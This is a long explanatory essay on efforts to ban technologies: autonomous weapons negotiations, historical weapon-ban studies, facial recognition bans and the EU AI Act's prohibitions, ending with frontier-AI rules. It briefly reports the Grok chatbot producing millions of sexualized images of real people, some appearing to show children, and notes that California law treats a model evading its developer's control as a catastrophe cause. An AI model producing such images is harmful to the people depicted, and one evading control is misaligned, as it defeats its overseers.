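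A compromise proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the promise of a binding treaty had been removed from the draft, but the experts were still to "negotiate" an agreement that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies also reported that Russia and the United States had resisted binding rules.

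The experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028 to write the agreement, starting from the elements they settled in September. In 2028 they must recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference left open whether the agreement will be binding, whether it will ban anything, and what human control will require in practice.

The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Writing an agreement goes further than listing what might go into one. But the experts still work by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. The countries that blocked a negotiating mandate in November have no obvious reason to change their minds by 2028.

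Supporters of a ban could do what the opponents of land mines did and negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists enough interested countries for this. The objection in 日本時事新聞 is that a treaty without the United States, Russia, China and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'. Departures from the mine ban by Russia's neighbours suggest that this worry could grow after countries join.

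### Are lasers a good precedent?

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch published *Precedent for Preemption*, which uses one case, the 1995 laser ban, to argue that governments could ban autonomous weapons in advance. It traces how supporters of the laser ban overcame objections much like those now raised against a ban on autonomous weapons. One was that a ban would affect useful technology. The laser ban had spared rangefinders, so Human Rights Watch argued that a ban on autonomous weapons needn't hold back other robots.

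A single success can show that a pre-emptive ban is possible, but not how likely another is. Human Rights Watch also helped lead the campaign whose chances it was assessing. It acknowledged that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare", whereas autonomous weapons might transform warfare, and it thought this difference made a ban more urgent.

Later that month Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that governments would refuse because of this difference. They had given up permanently blinding lasers, whose effects were limited and well understood, and could often use lasers that blind people temporarily instead. Nobody yet knew everything autonomous weapons could do, and these weapons had no alternative for some tasks, such as reacting faster than a person can.

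In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with the earlier ones against lasers and land mines to see which parts of a successful strategy would work again. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, not an object like a mine that campaigners can photograph next to its victims. They therefore recommended asking for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also thought campaigners relied too heavily on the claim that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, because better technology might make it false. The argument that being killed by a machine violates human dignity would still apply if the machine were perfectly accurate.

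The talks have supported the first piece of advice better than the second. The experts agreed in 2026 that people must exercise judgement and control over autonomous weapons, but not that machines must never target people. It isn't clear that the choice of strategy led to this result. A duty of human control may be easier to accept when each government can decide what it means.

### Twelve factors

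Crootof's longer article examines nine attempts to ban weapons. She lists the attempts to ban crossbows, bombing from the air, submarines and nuclear weapons as failures. The other five are the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives). She counts a ban as successful if governments adopted it and it limited the use of the weapon. She looked for what the successful bans had in common and identified eight factors.

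Watts conducted a similar survey the same year, sorting weapons into those that tolerate regulation and those that resist it. He named six considerations:

- how effective the weapon is
- how novel it is
- whether armies have deployed it
- whether medicine can cope with the wounds
- how far it disrupts military or social life
- how notorious it is

Crootof counts seven factors in his work. She merged the two lists into twelve and used them to compare lasers with autonomous weapons.

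| A ban is more likely to succeed if ... | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| the weapon is ineffective | Useful, but not uniquely so | No |
| other weapons can do the same job | Yes | Often not |
| it is familiar and well understood | Yes | No |
| earlier rules covered it or something similar | Not discussed | No |
| it is unlikely to disrupt war or society | Yes | No |
| armies don't already have it | Not used in combat | No |
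| it causes needless injury | Probably | Not necessarily |
| it can't distinguish between targets | Not discussed | No |
| it is notorious enough to inspire a campaign | Yes | Yes |
| enough governments are committed | Not discussed | No |
| the ban is clear and narrow | Yes | No |
| others can identify violations | Not discussed | No |

Of the factors on Crootof's list, only the public campaign clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She concluded that governments were unlikely to adopt a ban and should work on regulation instead, and 11 years later they still haven't adopted one. This is a modest success for her method, because most proposals to ban a useful weapon fail and someone could have made the same prediction without her list.

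Some of the entries have changed since 2015. About 98 countries now support binding rules or are open to negotiating them, compared with about five that called for a ban in 2014. The ICRC's proposal is much narrower than a complete ban, and the experts have agreed on a definition. But more armies have used weapons with some autonomy, and the war in Ukraine has made the military advantage clearer.

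Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied a wider range of cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They reviewed dozens of attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties, and judged how well each had worked. They allowed for some cheating when judging success, because hardly any rule of war has a perfect record.

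They grouped their criteria under desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether governments want a restriction, which depends on how valuable a weapon seems compared with how horrible it seems. Feasibility is whether the restriction can work, which depends on how clear it is, whether others can detect violations, and how many countries have to take part. They doubted that governments could ban all military uses of AI but thought limits on particular uses were possible.

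### Does military value decide the matter?

All these studies find that governments give up a weapon more easily when they don't need it, but the studies differ on whether anything can outweigh great military value.

In his earlier book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre argued that a ban on a weapon offering a decisive advantage was unlikely to work, however terrible the weapon was. Crootof thought that most failed bans had covered weapons that were both extremely effective and unique, but that the bans on chemical weapons and land mines had worked reasonably well even though both weapons were useful to armies.

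The difference is smaller than it looks. Gas and mines were useful, but neither decided wars between major powers, and armies could do most of the same things by other means. Chemical weapons were also less attractive to armies that expected the enemy to retaliate with them. So it helps to ask how much an army would gain from a weapon its enemies also had, and what it would use instead.

In a 2019 article on military AI, Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, used the history of nuclear weapons to argue that states can slow or contain an arms race even when the weapons matter a great deal to them. States have limited nuclear tests, the number of missiles and the spread of bombs to new countries. But the nuclear powers kept their arsenals, so this history is much better evidence that states can regulate a valuable weapon than that they can ban one.

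Whether militaries have a substitute for autonomous weapons depends heavily on the use. An army that gave up machines for hunting individual soldiers could still use artillery, infantry and, where jamming didn't stop them, piloted drones. But a human crew couldn't respond as quickly as an autonomous system to twenty missiles approaching a ship at once. The ICRC's proposal to treat weapons that target people differently from those that target military objects therefore has a better chance than a complete ban, although Russia and the United States have so far accepted neither.

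The studies also conflict about disruption. In Crootof's combined list, disruptive weapons are harder to ban. Scharre and Lamberth, however, count a threat to the social or political order as a reason to want a restriction. Medieval knights, for example, had good reason to dislike crossbows, which let a commoner with little training kill them. Both can be true, because those who lose from a new weapon will want to ban it and those who gain will resist.

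The studies also disagree about what kind of ban works best. Crootof thinks narrow bans do better, since the laser protocol attracted the major powers by exempting most lasers. Scharre and Lamberth think a simple, absolute rule such as "no gas" holds better than one that allows a weapon in some circumstances, because both sides can easily see when someone has broken it. Between the world wars, for example, governments agreed that submarines could sink merchant ships only after getting the people aboard to safety, but Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned this rule in the Second World War.

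Crootof may be right about what gets governments to sign a ban, and Scharre and Lamberth may be right about what gets armies to comply with it. A ban on machines that target people would be both narrow and simple to state, but it would be hard to monitor because the evidence of a violation would often be in the software.

### Few cases, long lists

Nine cases are too few to test eight factors. Suppose none of the factors mattered and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each case. A given factor would match the outcome in at least seven of the nine cases about 9% of the time. With eight factors, the chance that at least one would match that often, and so seem to explain the outcomes, is about 53%.

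The studies are better than this calculation suggests because they also draw on historical documents. For example, officials' own discussions show that the Pentagon cared about enemy lasers in 1995. But such evidence explains one decision at a time, and it doesn't show how much each factor would matter for another weapon. Crootof herself warns that her account may oversimplify, says her list isn't exhaustive, and gives the factors no weights.

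Some factors also nearly restate the outcome. Governments can't adopt a ban unless enough of them are committed to it, so "sufficient state commitment" doesn't explain why they adopted one. Other factors overlap. A weapon that causes horrible wounds tends to become notorious, so counting both factors gives the wounds double weight. The novelty and deployment conditions usually conflict, because a weapon that armies don't yet have is likely to be unfamiliar. Lasers met both only because doctors and engineers already understood what they did to eyes.

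Hindsight affects judgments of military value most of all. Once armies have given up a weapon, people easily conclude that they never needed it much. Supporters of the mine ban could draw that conclusion more easily before the war in Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth sensibly ask about perceived value, meaning how valuable officials believed the weapon was at the time. Ideally, a researcher would assess this by having someone who didn't know the outcome score documents from before the decision.

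It is hard even to judge whether a ban has succeeded. In 2015 Crootof counted nuclear weapons as a failure because a ban seemed out of reach. Two years later 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined, and the treaty probably hasn't changed how many of the weapons exist. Crootof also cited an American promise in 2014 to stop producing and acquiring banned mines as a sign that governments will give up useful weapons. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020. President Biden restored most of it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

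The most serious problem with several of these studies is that they treat the adoption of a ban and compliance with it as one outcome. Cruel injuries and a good campaign help explain why governments propose and adopt a ban, but compliance depends more on what armies would gain by breaking it, whether anyone would notice, and how the enemy would respond. Fear of retaliation helped the Geneva Protocol hold in Europe during the Second World War, even though there were no inspectors. Governments readily adopted the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union broke it. A ban may also look strong for decades only because nobody wants to use what it prohibits.

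The desirability and feasibility questions separate these outcomes better than Crootof's single list does, but not completely, because military value affects both the decision to sign and the temptation to cheat. Canfil's experiment with national security lawyers avoided some of these problems by changing a treaty's wording and keeping other things the same. Researchers can't test the effects of wars and weapons this way, because they can't assign them to countries at random.

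### Weapons that states dropped without a ban

Lists of attempted bans also leave out technologies that governments gave up without a ban. Maas examines these in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and argues that people underestimate how common such restraint has been, partly because technologies that were never built leave little evidence. Military programmes are often secret, and historians write more about the atomic bomb than about the countries that considered making one and stopped.

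Sweden worked towards a nuclear weapon after the Second World War and abandoned the effort in the 1960s. Its generals wanted the money for conventional forces, many politicians and voters opposed the bomb, and leaders expected some American protection in a war with the Soviet Union. Signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 mostly confirmed a decision Sweden had already made.

Cases like this weaken the claim that states inevitably build any useful weapon they can. They also suggest that studies of bans may give too much credit to treaties and campaigns, since cost, an alliance or a change of plan can also lead a state to give up a weapon. But restraint is often hard to tell from a lack of interest, because a government that cancels a weapon that doesn't work hasn't shown that it would give up one that did.

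Restraint of this kind can also end without anyone breaking a promise. In the early 1960s the United States tested reactor engines for a cruise missile that could have flown very long distances at low altitude, trailing radioactive exhaust. It cancelled the missile in 1964, when ballistic missiles could do the job better and nobody had found a safe place for a test flight. No treaty banned such missiles in the meantime, and in October 2025 Russia announced that it had flown a nuclear-powered cruise missile for 14,000 kilometres.

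## 2019 to 2026: facial recognition and the European Union's list of forbidden AI uses

Local bans on police facial recognition have been much easier to adopt than weapons treaties, and easier to undo. New Orleans banned police use of the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again in July 2022. The European Union took longer, but its AI Act of 2024 covers 27 countries. The Act bans a short list of AI uses, several of which involve faces, and allows the rest, some under conditions.

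Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and looks for a similar set. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored image, while police usually compare an unknown face with a large database. They can search after a crime, using a picture from a security camera, or live, by checking everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist.

### San Francisco's ban

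In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The vote was 8 to 1, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the measure.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code- Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information from it. The supervisors found that the technology's danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that it would make racial injustice worse.

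The same law set up a permit system for other surveillance equipment, such as licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors. A department that wants this equipment must first report on what it would cost and how it would be likely to affect civil liberties. A city committee then drafts a policy and holds a public hearing, and the supervisors vote on the policy. The supervisors could have put facial recognition through this procedure, but evidently thought that no conditions would be enough.

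Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the city's review of surveillance to the false arrest of Denise Green, after a licence-plate reader wrongly identified her car as stolen. Campaigners also worried about errors in facial recognition, particularly with women and people of colour. But EFF argued that accurate software would still be dangerous, because police could use it to track people in real time. A civil liberties lawyer who helped draft the law pointed to the technology's use in China to control the population, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019).

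Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought the comparison with China had little basis. According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, he said the software would help police find suspects and missing people faster and more cheaply.

Few people in San Francisco opposed the ban, and the police weren't using the software at the time. But the drafters overlooked city employees' iPhones, which unlock by recognizing their owners' faces. Within months, the supervisors had to amend the law so that employees could keep the phones.

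By 2022, communities and states had passed roughly two dozen facial recognition bans of various kinds, according to Metz's *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*. Many came in 2020, when protests over the police killing of George Floyd increased support for limits on police surveillance. Portland, Oregon, went further than most by also barring private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

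A city's ban doesn't apply to neighboring police forces. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked other forces to run at least five facial recognition searches for them since 2019. None produced a match.

### New Orleans and Virginia change their minds

The New Orleans ban had more to do with distrust of the police. The city council passed it a month after a local news site revealed that officers had been using facial recognition despite years of denials (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020)).

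Killings then rose to numbers last seen in the mid-2000s, and in July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use the software for 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). Officers needed a superior's permission. Three council members wanted a judge to approve each search, but the criminal court judges objected that they needed to understand the technology better before taking part. In August the council voted 6 to 0 for weaker safeguards that did not require a judge's approval (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022)).

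Records that Politico obtained suggest the software was of little use at first. Police ran 15 searches in roughly the first year. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. All but one of the searches were for Black suspects.

Meanwhile, a private non-profit called Project NOLA was running live facial recognition on its own cameras in New Orleans and sending alerts to officers' phones. The 2022 rules allowed searches only in specific cases of violent crime, so *Project Dystopia*, by the privacy group EPIC, calls the police's use of these alerts a clear violation. EPIC campaigns against the technology, but its reading of the rules seems right. The police superintendent stopped the alerts in April 2025. A council member then proposed legalizing live recognition but withdrew the plan that August, saying it needed more study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision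 on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

Virginia changed course even faster. A law that took effect in July 2021 barred local and campus police from using facial recognition unless the legislature authorized it, which it did the next spring. State Senator Scott Surovell, who proposed the change, told Metz that police should treat a match as a lead and find independent evidence before arresting anyone. He also noted that the 2021 law had let state police keep using the software, including on behalf of local police.

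Virginia's police may use only facial recognition software that has scored at least 98% in federal accuracy tests across demographic groups. The score measures how often the software finds someone who is in the database, so the rule doesn't limit how often it picks out an innocent person when the culprit isn't in the database.

In 2020, California began a three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras. An attempt to make it permanent failed in the state senate, so the moratorium expired.

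### What the accuracy tests show

Campaigners often cite *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed whether a face was male or female. One program was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study is evidence of poor training data, but it is weak evidence of how often police software names the wrong person, because the programs didn't identify anyone.

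The best early evidence on identification came from a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency whose tests Virginia relies on. The agency tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. When comparing two pictures, many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate showed much smaller differences. Most of the pictures came from official sources such as visa applications and police mugshots, so results for blurry security footage could be worse.

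Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition with volunteers walking past police cameras. In results published in 2023, the system identified 89% of the people on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alarm for about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting used for these figures, but at settings that accepted weaker matches, the system made more mistakes with Black people.

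A false alarm rate of one in 6,000 can mean many of the alerts are wrong. Suppose 30,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system should catch about nine of them and raise about five false alarms, so over a third of its alerts would be wrong. If only one person on the watchlist walks past, about five in six alerts would be wrong.

London's Metropolitan Police now does much better than this, partly because it uses a stricter setting. In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which only ten were false. Eight of those ten involved Black people. If 30% of the passers-by had been Black and errors fell at random, at least eight of the ten would involve Black people only about once in 600 times. The software may be worse at recognizing Black faces, but a watchlist containing many Black people could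 also produce this imbalance, because Black passers-by would have more chances to resemble somebody on it.

The software that British police used to search old photographs was racially biased. The laboratory tested it on people who weren't in the database and found that, at one setting, it returned a wrong match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The government published these results in December 2025, after police had been using the software for years.

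### Wrongful arrests and effects on crime

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched security footage with his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2022 Randal Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. By early 2025 reporters had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches, and most of the people arrested were Black.

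These cases prove that the harm is real, but they don't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many searches American police run, and police don't always tell a suspect that they used the software. Detectives' methods were at fault as well as the algorithms. Police often confirmed a match by showing a witness the suspect's photograph in a line-up. That is a poor check, because the software picks people who look like the culprit, and a witness may well make the same mistake. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed to stop arresting people based on a match alone or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

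The evidence on crime is thinner. Police forces usually count arrests. The Metropolitan Police made 962 after live alerts in the same year to September 2025, but some of those people would have been caught anyway, and officers might have made other arrests if they hadn't been standing by the cameras. When New Orleans was reconsidering its ban, the American Civil Liberties Union of Louisiana said there was no evidence that facial recognition would reduce violence.

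In a 2024 paper in the journal *Cities*, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. They found that violent crime, including homicide, fell in cities whose police adopted facial recognition, relative to those whose police didn't. The study is large and compares each city with its own past. But a police force that buys this software may be modernizing in other ways too, and no statistical method can fully rule out that those changes explain the result. Johnson and colleagues had linked the software to wider racial gaps in arrests in an earlier paper, but the 2024 paper found no such effect for violent offences.

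The argument for banning facial recognition because it makes errors has therefore weakened for the best systems, though not for every system that police use. EFF's argument about tracking has become stronger, because more accurate software tracks people better.

### Britain allows it first and writes the rules later

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges' face once while he was shopping in Cardiff in 2017 and again at a protest the next year. He sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

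The judges rejected Bridges' argument that the scanning was out of proportion to its benefits. Police could therefore continue if they wrote better rules, and South Wales Police did. Other forces followed, relying on general police powers and on privacy, equality and human rights law. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) complains that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation.

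The government accepts that a specific law is needed, but its proposals are not law yet. It consulted the public from December 2025 to February 2026 (Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025)). In May it said the rules would be part of a Police Reform Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. On November 4 it promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog, and said facial recognition helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year (Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)).

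Police have meanwhile come to depend on facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* describes plans for fixed live cameras in central London, and the home secretary has acknowledged that the technology is moving faster than the law. The day after the government promised safeguards, IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending live recognition to immigration enforcement at transport hubs and public events. A watchdog could restrain some of these uses, but a proposal to ban live recognition would now face far more police opposition than in 2017.

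### The AI Act's two tracks

The European Union decided what to ban before most of its police forces had started using live facial recognition. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and bans some biometric uses of AI. It also bans AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, "social scoring" that leads to unfair treatment, and predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime.

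The high-risk track permits AI in sensitive areas, such as hiring, education, welfare, policing and border control, and in products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must assess its risks, test it, check its training data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. The company usually certifies its own compliance, but some systems need an outside assessment. Employers, public bodies and others who use the system also have duties, such as monitoring it and keeping records. The Act sets only light rules or none for most other AI, apart from separate duties for general-purpose models.

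Four of the Article 5 bans concern biometrics, meaning measurements of people's faces, voices or bodies.

The first forbids building or expanding a facial recognition database through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. Its obvious target is Clearview AI, an American company that has collected tens of billions of pictures and sells searches to police. European privacy regulators had already imposed roughly €100 million in fines on Clearview under older law, but had trouble collecting them. The ban doesn't stop a company from scraping faces to train an image generator, because that doesn't create a database for recognizing people.

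Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers doubted that the software worked, since people show feelings differently across cultures and situations, and they thought workers and pupils could not easily refuse. A call centre therefore can't use AI to judge from employees' voices whether they are angry, but it can use it on customers.

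The third ban covers sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. A company can still label its pictures by skin colour to check that its software works equally well for everyone.

The last is the ban on "real-time" identification by police in public places. It has three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
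- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, police can use live recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get permission in advance from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission and apply within 24 hours, but if the application fails they must stop and delete the data. They may look only for specific people. A British-style van that checks shoppers against thousands of faces, including those of people wanted for minor offences, would be very hard to justify under these rules.

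The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning them, so whether a search is banned depends partly on how soon it happens. A search after a short delay still counts as real-time, so that police can't get around the ban by waiting a few minutes, but the Act doesn't specify a maximum delay. In 2025, Hungary outlawed the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Rights groups argued that this broke the ban, since attending a march isn't on the Act's list of serious crimes. Whether they were right depended partly on how quickly police compared the pictures.

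National security and military uses are outside the Act altogether.

### How a full ban acquired exceptions

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed a ban on police use of live facial recognition, with some exceptions. These were broader than the exceptions in the final law and covered suspects in 32 kinds of crime. The European Union's data protection authorities responded in June by calling for a complete ban on live recognition in public places.

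The European Parliament sided with them in June 2023, voting for a complete ban on live recognition in public after rejecting an attempt by the largest party to restore the exceptions. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards, and to require a court's permission for searches of recorded footage. National governments, which control the police and share lawmaking with the Parliament, wanted to keep the exceptions.

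Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023 after about three days of talks. The Parliament gave up the complete ban in return for the shorter list of crimes, stronger controls on each use, and bans on scraping faces and on emotion recognition at work and school, none of which the Commission had proposed. Negotiators dropped the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from European digital rights and human rights groups, still lists the lack of such a ban as a serious gap.

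As with the laser protocol of 1995, governments accepted a ban once it spared the uses they cared about. Employers and schools had a weaker case for using emotion recognition than police had for using facial recognition to find a terrorist, and they played a smaller part in the negotiations.

### Fines on each track

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking a rule on high-risk AI systems, the limit is €15 million or 3%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures in each case.

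*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the lower limit on fines to somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees (called small mid-caps), but only for lesser offences. The gap between the limits for lesser and more serious offences is therefore widest for these companies.

| Company | Maximum fine for breaking a ban | Maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty |
|---|---|---|
| Large, €10 billion turnover | €700 million | €300 million |
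| Small mid-cap, €100 million turnover | €35 million | €3 million |
| Small, €10 million turnover | €700,000 | €300,000 |

Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined. A police force that breaks the ban on live recognition may therefore face no fine, even though the ban applies only to police forces.

### Two new bans

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The proposal contained no new bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

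Weeks later, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Nudification apps had existed for years, but Grok made the same ability available to a mass audience.

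Spain proposed adding a ban to the package. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects member states' responses. Ireland and Belgium supported the idea, though Ireland wanted careful drafting and Belgium didn't want it to delay the rest of the package. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed adding any bans because the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2 and companies needed to know in good time whether they would start then.

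The Parliament backed a similar ban in March, and the two sides agreed on a text on May 7. The regulation appeared in the Union's official journal on July 24, and the bans have applied since December 2, 2026.

One ban covers AI that creates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material.

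The European Union regulation applies the bans to companies that supply AI in two situations. The first is when a system is intended to produce the forbidden material, as a nudification app is. The second is when people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from a system, such as a general image generator, without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These might include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and acting on reports of abuse. Users break the law only if they use a system to make the forbidden material on purpose, so getting such an image by accident isn't illegal.

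The provision about safeguards deals with a weakness that purpose tests have had since 1899. A company can't escape the ban by giving its product an innocent purpose if it is obvious how people will use it. The provision also makes the ban work partly like a permit system, because an image generator is lawful only if it has good safeguards, though nobody has to approve it in advance.

Lawmakers wrote several other limits into the rules. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies don't count as realistic. Changing the background of an existing nude picture is allowed, but making it more revealing isn't. Doctors may use AI on images of patients, even without consent in an emergency. The ban on child abuse material allows for police investigations and for testers who check whether a model's safeguards work, where national law gives them a defence.

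A 2024 directive already requires EU countries to make it a crime to create and publish fake sexual images of someone without consent. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German digital rights group, supported the ban because rules such as the Digital Services Act deal mainly with how such images spread on platforms. The new bans also apply to the makers of the tools, which is more practical when one app has thousands of users.

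### Were they rushed?

The AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to publication, while the new bans took about five months from the governments' discussion of Spain's idea. EDRi and its allies, including AlgorithmWatch, agreed that the harm was severe but thought lawmakers had used the wrong procedure. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of bans every year, and the groups wanted new bans to come from such a review, with proper consultation, particularly of the people affected. They urged the Parliament to reject the whole package, mostly because of the delays and weaker safeguards elsewhere in it.

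They have a point about consultation, since the Commission couldn't have studied the effects of bans that weren't in its proposal. But a proposal from the annual review would have had to go through the same two lawmaking bodies, and the apps would have stayed on sale in the meantime. According to Cuatrecasas, the negotiators also made the text more precise than either side's first version.

EDRi's paper also objects to the wording. The groups feared that companies would block lawful material, such as consensual adult content and sexual health information, and that developers would be liable whenever someone misused a general-purpose system. The final text permits consensual images and requires only reasonable safeguards. Still, a company that runs a general image generator can't easily check whether the person in a photograph has consented, and if it faces a fine of 7% of its turnover, it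 will probably refuse anything doubtful.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, can't watch what people do with it or withdraw it from their computers. The regulation allows for this by making the standard for safeguards depend partly on how the developer released the system, and by excluding "significant technical modification". It doesn't define "significant", and a skilled person may need very little work to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

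The bans also stop at the border. As EDRi's paper points out, companies in the Union can still develop forbidden systems and export them.

### The permits will have to wait

The same regulation that added the bans postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, 16 months later than planned, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest, but the Parliament and national governments insisted on fixed dates.

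A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. EDRi's paper criticizes this exemption because it gives companies a reason to sell early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

A ban needs much less preparation than a permit system. Officials can forbid emotion recognition in schools without agreeing on how to measure its accuracy, but they can't certify hiring software until somebody has decided what counts as good enough. The Act has restricted live facial recognition searches by police since February 2025, but its rule that police need permission for many searches of recorded footage is one of the postponed duties. Until that rule applies, only national law and older privacy rules limit those searches.

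## 2023 to 2026: conditions on frontier AI and proposals to ban superintelligence

The European Union bans some uses of AI, such as collecting images of strangers' faces or making fake nude images of them, but its bans do not limit how capable a general-purpose model may become. In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and business leaders signed a letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws that put conditions on frontier developers. Members of the US Congress and the British Parliament had also introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that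 outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The rules that developers face now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and a report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

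The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also have one of a few causes, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, attacking computers without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. But the law sets no maximum risk. Each company writes its own limits, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking them, so a company with a lax plan is within the law as long as it follows that plan.

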